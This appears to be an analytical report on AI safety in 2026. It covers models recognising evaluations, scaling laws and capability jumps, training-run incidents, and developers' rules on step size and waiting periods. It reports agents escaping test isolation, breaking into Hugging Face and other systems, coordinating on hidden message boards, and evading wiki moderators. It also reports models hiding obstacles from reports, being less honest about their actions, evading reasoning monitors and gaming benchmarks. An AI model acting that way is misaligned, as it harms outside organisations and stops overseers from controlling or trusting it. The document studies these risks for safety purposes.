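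A developer who had run only the previous test would have predicted no attacks, but a different proxy produced some. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated hacking tests in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Other AI models simulated all the systems, so nothing real was at risk. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the systems might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

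The institute's sabotage tests have given more consistent results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. The institute got the same result when it later tested Astra. These results are reassuring only about one kind of behaviour in one simulated workplace.

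A simulated deployment uses real requests instead of invented ones. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and let the new model take that step with simulated tools. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol's received 73, so OpenAI predicted about half as much serious misbehaviour from Astra. OpenAI published this forecast as the release began, before outside use could test it, and says the forecast applies mainly to internal use.

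Even a simulation this large can miss something rare. The monitor flagged no action at its highest severity level, which is for behaviour that forms part of a wider harmful plan. If the monitor catches every such case, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, or about 55 cases in a million tasks.

### Models that recognise the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. OpenAI reports that during one part of o3's training, this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developers did not intend. The rise happened before any safety training, and OpenAI had not trained the model on such tests. The rate stayed at zero on ordinary tests of ability.

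The trend extends beyond one company. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts in which leading models were good at distinguishing tests from real conversations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within months.

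The table gives recent figures for OpenAI's models. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for deception.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
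| OpenAI's simulated deployment | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated deployment | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The real conversations behind that simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests it does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning. Removing passages about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and inserting such passages led to less. The effect was clear but partial, so the model's behaviour did not depend on recognition alone.

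Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with roughly similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, but often misidentified the purpose. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions.

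If a model recognises half of its tests, the other half may still be informative. OpenAI removed every simulated-deployment task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This filtering works only if models always write down that they have noticed a test. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of runs when a model mentions the test in 20%. He also worries that attempts to reduce recognition will only make it less visible.

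Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, partly because it had only three days for testing. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. Rodriguez (2026) writes that Astra's testers couldn't tell whether it was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. This describes Apollo's position fairly, but OpenAI also relied on its own tests and on the simulated deployment, where Astra mentioned being tested in only 9.6% of runs.

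Developers can make their tests more realistic, and the four models that Souly and colleagues studied could not reliably tell the simulated company from real use. But OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a tentative example, based on a few days' work with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Telling Fable 5.1 that it was in a benchmark reduced its cheating only from 57% to 53%, while the same sentence reduced Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. Someone who had checked the test only on Fable 5.1 would have wrongly concluded that recognizing a test would hardly affect Fable 5.2's cheating.

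## Measurements of AI scaling: whether a small increase in compute brings a small change

Scaling AI in small steps is safer only if a slightly larger model is only slightly more dangerous. Developers often measure a step in compute, the number of calculations that training takes. Researchers can predict very well how a model's average error changes with compute, but they can predict changes in its abilities and behaviour much less well.

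### Scaling laws

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. During this phase, known as pretraining, the model's average error, or loss, falls in a regular way as compute grows:

loss = E + A × C^(−b).

Here C is compute, and E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A and b from small models. If b is 0.05, doubling the compute removes about 3% of the loss above E, and ten times the compute removes about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues helped establish these scaling laws in 2020, and developers now use them to plan large training runs from sets of smaller ones, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) explains.

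Safe Bayesian optimization needs a maximum rate of change. A scaling law gives developers something like this for the loss, but to choose a safe increase in compute, they would need a similar rule for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026, shows how loosely the two are connected. It reports the loss, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The middle column of the table converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

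| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He doesn't know which abilities will appear next, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

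### From smooth error to sudden success

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that such abilities are hard to predict because the smaller models all perform about equally badly, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the sudden jumps in measured ability. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets credit only when all of them are right, steady improvement on each step can produce a sudden rise in the score.

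| Compute | Error rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 53% |

The reply is only partly reassuring, because many harms are also all or nothing. A hacker who gets 45 of 50 steps right has not broken in, so a developer who measures only completed attacks would see almost nothing at first. Measuring each step, as the reply suggests, would give earlier warning, provided that the developer knows what the steps are.

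In this example, small increments would also help. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% takes about 120 times as much compute, so a developer who tested after every doubling would measure it about seven times along the way. A longer task needs more compute before the success rate starts to rise, but the rise is about as gradual.

Some changes happen over a smaller increase in compute. In its assessment of OpenAI's safety framework, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase. Testing after every doubling would give two or three readings during that increase, and testing after every fourfold increase would give only one or two. SaferAI thinks a change over a threefold increase or less could conceivably alter the risk. Such a change could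 start and finish between two tests at fourfold intervals.

Trends can also reverse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* notes that as models grow, they get worse at some tasks and then, on some of those tasks, improve again. A developer who saw a dangerous ability weaken across several small models might wrongly conclude that larger ones would be safe.

### Predicting abilities before training

Forecasts have improved since that dispute. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a formula for task performance that holds across a thousandfold range of training compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted directly from the pretraining budget, without separately predicting the loss.

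These results are less useful when developers change their training methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says that accuracy is predictable in controlled settings, but that noisy scores, emergent abilities and differences in training often break the trend in realistic ones. Models with similar pretraining compute can differ widely after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. A company can therefore forecast its next model better if it keeps its training methods fixed than if it changes them at every step, as frontier companies often do.

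A forecast of this kind also needs a benchmark for the ability it predicts. OpenAI acknowledged a related difficulty in September 2026, when it set out its hopes for safety cases in AI training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company said these were hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but OpenAI has access to its own unpublished results.

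### A smooth index and an abrupt benchmark

Two measures of AI progress in 2026 give very different impressions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, which allows the fairest comparison between companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's president called this "a meaningful step change".

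Both measures can be right, because scores on a single benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve. A simple version is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

where a sets the steepness. Suppose ability is the score on Epoch's index, which rises by about seven points in six months. If the curve passes through the March and September results, the first two of those points raise the ARC-AGI-3 score from 0.5% to just under 3%, while the last two raise it from 24% to 63%. Ability grows at the same pace throughout.

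This curve gives about 30% for late July, close to the actual score. It fits the spring less well. It gives about 2% for the end of April, but ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports only 0.43% for GPT-5.5. These results are too few to establish that steady progress explains the jump, but they show that the jump doesn't require a sudden acceleration.

The index stays smooth partly because it combines many such curves, which rise at different times. Its scale is also arbitrary, as Globaia, a website that charts it, points out. But Epoch AI found that the index's growth sped up after April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year, roughly when developers began to focus on reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

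When an ability could be dangerous past some threshold, how that ability changes with compute matters more than how average performance changes. A developer who needs to know whether a model can break out of an isolated test environment learns little from a further seven-point gain on a general index. The index may help predict when models will gain a new ability, but only if someone already knows how difficult that ability is on the same scale.

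Tests also give poor warning at the bottom of an S-curve, where success is rare. If a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that 200 attempts will all fail. If the next model succeeds in 1%, it is twice as dangerous, but there is still a 13% chance that 200 attempts will all fail. To detect the change reliably, the developer would need to run thousands of attempts or give partial credit for each step.

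The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how quickly an ability can go from nearly absent to common, and a dangerous ability could do the same. The benchmark is a set of closed puzzles, and a high score on it doesn't make a model dangerous.

### Whether tendencies change gradually

A model's tendencies are what it is inclined to do with its abilities, such as deceiving users or going beyond its instructions. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues showed that a tendency can change a great deal with very little compute, since GPT-4o's brief extra training used far less than its pretraining. Comparing the model before and after that training doesn't show whether the change was gradual, but the training as a whole was a tiny step in compute.

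Successive versions of OpenAI's Astra show smaller changes, and not all in the same direction. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and more willing to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to reuse the pretrained model for further reinforcement learning, which could change these tendencies without new pretraining.

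The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 5 to 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on several professional and scientific benchmarks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found similar results for the two models on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

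These comparisons cover only a few versions, and a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well in it. Still, they don't support the idea that tendencies follow a scaling law, so a developer can't assume that a small gain in ability will bring only a small change in honesty or obedience.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure of step size

Even for abilities, raw compute misses much of the progress. *Effective compute* tries to correct for better algorithms:

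effective compute = actual compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a company triples its compute and finds a method that needs half as much to reach the same result, effective compute grows sixfold. Under a limit on actual compute, this would count as a threefold step. Epoch AI estimates such efficiency gains by combining the trend in capabilities with data on the compute each model used. This works well for past gains, but a developer choosing the next step must predict how much a new method will help.

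Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to the Epoch estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, lead writers of the International AI Safety Report, reached a similar conclusion about the wider field in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025). They noted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to 25% that year, and said that this and similar gains had come largely without larger training runs.

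The software around a model can matter as much as its training. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% without retraining when a different setup let it keep its reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations. Some gains of this kind are narrow. The Decoder describes a test in which custom software took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% in a familiar environment, while the model scored zero in an unfamiliar one. A developer still has to test a model with the tools it will use, and again when those tools change.

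SaferAI adds that such improvements continue after release. It expects people to find, within a year, better ways to use a model than any its evaluators tried. The danger from an unchanged model can therefore grow after the developer has finished the stage.

Running many copies also increases what a model can do. If one copy has a 0.5% chance of breaking into a system, 1,000 independent attempts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of the same model often fail in the same way, so their attempts may be far from independent. But cooperating copies can divide the work and share what they find, which might let them complete tasks that no single copy could.

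AI may also speed up the search for better algorithms. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded 23% of the time on research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% of the time in October. Across all task lengths, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing some of the code that runs finished models. Pachocki thinks it conceivable that agents will start to find major improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. If they do, a company that only doubles its compute at each stage could be taking much larger steps than it intends.

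Pachocki instead proposes basing common limits on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity would reflect better pretraining algorithms as well as extra compute, but it would miss most improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning models transformed what AI could do in the almost three years between them. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

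Comparing companies is also difficult, because they use different data and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft made such a comparison for one model by using OpenAI's test data with permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

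Nobody knows how close the models are to the floor, either. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, but 44% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit that allows equal reductions in perplexity could permit increasingly large steps in ability.

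## AI training and test runs that did harm in 2026

Developers who can't predict what a model will do have to find out by training and testing it. In 2026, several training and test runs reached real systems that belonged to other people. Most involved AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). The known harm was limited, but it happened during development, not through a released product.

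### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents stuck on very hard tasks began looking for answers on outside systems. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

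On 9 July, an agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Two days later, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for other systems and some private data. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reports that four other services were affected, which OpenAI did not name.

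OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They reported in August that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face. The figures cover only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked the investigators to examine, according to Fortune.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so at most a few per cent joined the attack, but more than half of those on the message board did. Once one agent had found a way in, hundreds of others could use it. Testing a single copy would have revealed little of this, so the number of agents running at once is part of the step size.

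OpenAI describes the model behind most of the attack as an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not unusually large. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model, it found that agents had probed the limits of their environment more often as training went on. Training had rewarded some of this probing. A limit on model size would not have flagged this model as dangerous, but someone monitoring for probing could have seen it increase.

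The tests also lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its customers. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, the instructions and software from its public product could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In this respect, the tests were more dangerous than ordinary use of a released model would have been, although the classical staged plan assumes that tests are safer.

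Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack and informed law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI later quarantined the research model and strengthened its security. Stolen credentials can be replaced, but nobody can be sure of recalling private data once it is public, so that part of the harm, though small, may be irreversible.

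### Other systems that agents reached

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the first in April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

On 18 June, OpenAI agents reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Tests that Meta and Google ran with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, also reached real systems. In all three cases, it is unclear how much harm was done and how much of it, if any, was repaired.

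OpenAI's agents also used public websites to exchange messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, according to Fortune. The posts stopped abruptly after visits to the site that the researchers traced to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

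Most effects elsewhere were minor, but some people had to deal with them. Fortune describes agents making nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. Agents also requested one page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, which left a user's access key in a public log.

OpenAI describes another case, a hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools. The institute meant the agents to attack only simulated networks, but it had not told them explicitly how they could use the open internet, and it considers this a possible contributing cause of what went wrong. A developer can therefore lose control of a test even when isolation has not failed.

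The full number of such cases is unknown. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that, by 1 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and said the Hugging Face attack was the most severe case it had found so far. The count of organisations covers notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It does not measure successful break-ins, and some of the activity may have done little or no damage.

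### The September incident

OpenAI's next disclosed failure did much less harm. An agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach an outside chatbot and sent it 18 questions, 14 of which included clues from the task. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying that training had "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but the penalty had not prevented it.

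In its safety case for the run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

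OpenAI's report dates the incident to 20 September. A syndicated article on NDTV gives 2 September, which is probably a misprint for the 20th. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. This also suggests that OpenAI discovered the incident on the day it happened.

OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented this access, and abandoned training of that model. It then had teams of agents look for other weaknesses. The agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every remaining outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training without internet access.

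### How long the harm went unnoticed

The table gives the dates for each main case.

| Incident | When the harm occurred | When the developer detected it | When it was disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | By June; start unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government; public date unknown |
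| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; connected to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Meta's test with Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's test with Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent and the outside chatbot | 20 September | Apparently the same day | By 25 September |

OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the Medicare event, and 12 weeks passed before it told the government. In July, Hugging Face cut off the attackers six days before OpenAI's alert. The table can include only harm that someone discovered. Cases with longer delays are more likely to be missing, so the typical delay may be longer than these dates suggest.

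The harm here happened quickly but the developer noticed it late, which affects the next decision in the same way as the delayed harm in Liski and Salanié's model. If harm takes an average of six weeks to come to light, and the delay is exponentially distributed, a developer who starts with a 10% chance of hidden harm needs about 14 weeks without bad news to bring that probability below 1%. Three days without bad news would reduce it only to about 9.4%.

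On 5 July, OpenAI began investigating an outage that agents in its hacking tests had caused, and it then rebuilt the affected service. By 8 July, the tests were running again and agents had regained internet access. OpenAI restarted the tests without knowing about the Medicare event, which had happened almost three weeks earlier. It did not learn of that event until August.

Some of the delay occurred because a warning was not passed on. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the board or understand the danger. The four conditions for safer small steps require a developer to act on warnings as well as detect them.

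Better monitoring could shorten the delay. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left time to stop the attack. This estimate is plausible but generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

### Near misses or late warnings

These cases can be read as near misses from which developers learned in time. After the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", the company suspended some training and tightened its rules. It had already drawn a similar lesson from limited use of an unreleased model by its own staff. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI said that because it had expanded access gradually, "we were able to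 find and address gaps" before more people used the model.

The September incident gives this reading some support. The agent reached the internet again, but it did little there, and OpenAI appears to have noticed within a day instead of after a week or more. OpenAI then deliberately searched for weaknesses and found more routes out before any led to another reported break-in. This resembles the useful kind of small step, in which people use experience at one level to build protection before the next.

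On the other reading, developers missed the warnings that came before the harm and received others only after it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's repairs in early July lasted only a few days, and its repairs after the attack did not prevent the September incident. Each time, OpenAI had restarted work while another way out was still open.

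The latest repairs may also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

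The two readings fit different parts of the record. Developers learned from harm they survived, and OpenAI's detection seems to have improved. But OpenAI found out about the July attack only after the damage was done, which would have been too late if it had been catastrophic.

These cases show that a training or test run can harm outsiders and that its developer may not find out for weeks. Nobody has reported harm close to the scale of a catastrophe, so the cases don't show that such a run can cause one. The limited harm isn't strong evidence of safety either, because it was partly due to what the agents were trying to do. They were looking for answers to a test, and some refused to join the attack. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The cases don't show how much harm agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done.

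## The rules AI developers set on step size, waiting and stopping

AI companies began writing rules about step size several years before these incidents. The early rules measured a step in effective compute and required tests for dangerous abilities at fixed intervals. Newer rules and proposals apply mainly at particular moments, such as when a company starts training a model, begins using it internally or releases it.

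### Compute intervals and safety buffers

In 2023, OpenAI said it would test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Testers would fine-tune the model to bring out those abilities, then score it with and without its safeguards. Anthropic chose a fourfold interval that year, and Google DeepMind a sixfold one in 2024. SaferAI's *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* called Anthropic's approach potentially unsafe because SaferAI thought the risk could change within a threefold increase. It called OpenAI's approach wiser, if the company could stick to it.

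A developer who tests at intervals also needs a safety buffer, with the alarm set at a lower level of ability than the dangerous one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of compute, and the alarm is set at the ability a model reaches with 100 units, which gives a sixfold buffer. A model tested at 99 units passes. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute, the next test comes at 396 units and raises the alarm in time. If the developer waits for an eightfold increase, the next test comes at 792 units, when the model is already dangerous. The interval must therefore be no longer than the buffer, just as a step must be no longer than the warning zone.

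The buffer also has to cover abilities that people find only after release, as thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. If better tools could later add as much ability as a threefold increase in compute, the requirement becomes

interval × later gain ≤ buffer.

Twofold intervals then need a buffer of at least sixfold, and fourfold intervals need at least twelvefold. These sizes are right only if the developer knows how much compute separates the alarm from the danger, and forecasts of specific abilities are rarely accurate enough to show this.

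In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, which grew out of the 2023 version, was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published that November, describes OpenAI's process in terms of access. It divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, use by staff and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

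Reviewing a model at each change of access can catch gains that a compute interval would miss, such as those from reinforcement learning or better tools. But it doesn't by itself limit how much more capable a new model may be than the last one. A company could follow the procedure exactly and still take a very large step in ability during the research stage, when most of the 2026 incidents happened.

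### A limit relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared standards to limit how far superintelligent AI can exceed people. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also proposed a series of capability thresholds. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

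Under affirmative learning, a limit on the final level reduces the total risk, which small steps alone can't do. But this limit isn't fixed, and it would offer little protection if developers raised it mainly because earlier models had caused no disaster. It would be more useful if they raised it only after better monitoring or alignment had made the next level safer.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have become more capable. Altman called the limit a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying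 that there are no limits. That criticism fits the proposal so far, because a limit that can be raised does not constrain developers until someone decides who may raise it and on what evidence.

### Waiting before a model improves its successors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals the same day. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, writes that Amodei is concerned with how fast AI advances, whereas OpenAI is concerned with how much smarter than people it should become. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks developers can change the odds of disaster, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability. This is an argument for using the time between steps to build better protection.

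The main waiting rule proposed by Anthropic's CEO covers recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. The wait begins when training ends and applies to any model that advances the frontier. Security and safety researchers can use the model sooner if Anthropic has found it safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

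Amodei argues that even a 14-day wait prevents the tightest loop, in which each new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives researchers time to study the new model. Whether they would discover serious harm in that time depends on how long it stays hidden. OpenAI detected the Hugging Face attack after about a week, but took at least six weeks to learn of the Medicare event. The table applies the earlier formula for delayed harm to average delays of one week and six weeks. It starts with a 10% chance that harm has already happened and shows the chance that remains if nothing comes to light.

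| Wait without bad news | Average delay of one week | Average delay of six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| 60 days | under 0.01% | 2.6% |
| 90 days | under 0.01% | 1.3% |

Fourteen days is a useful test for harm that is discovered as quickly as the July attack was, but a poor one for cases like Medicare. Detection may have improved since July. In September, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

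The rule also leaves several ways for harm to occur. A model can escape during training, before the wait begins, as the agent did in September. During the wait, staff may still use the model for other work. Smaller steps could also weaken the safeguard, because the proposed law would cover only significantly more capable models. A company that improved its model through many small updates might argue that none of them required a wait.

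Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main purpose was to better secure its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and improve its alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Smaller research projects continue during the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems. It also says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

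Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives these median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
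| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the second row generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A single late start causes little delay overall if researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, because they can use the better methods when the run begins.

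By this estimate, even the legal version gains much less time than Amodei has said would be useful. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. The six-week delay may still be worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous models arrive, because security work finished before a run protects that run.

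### When progress speeds up

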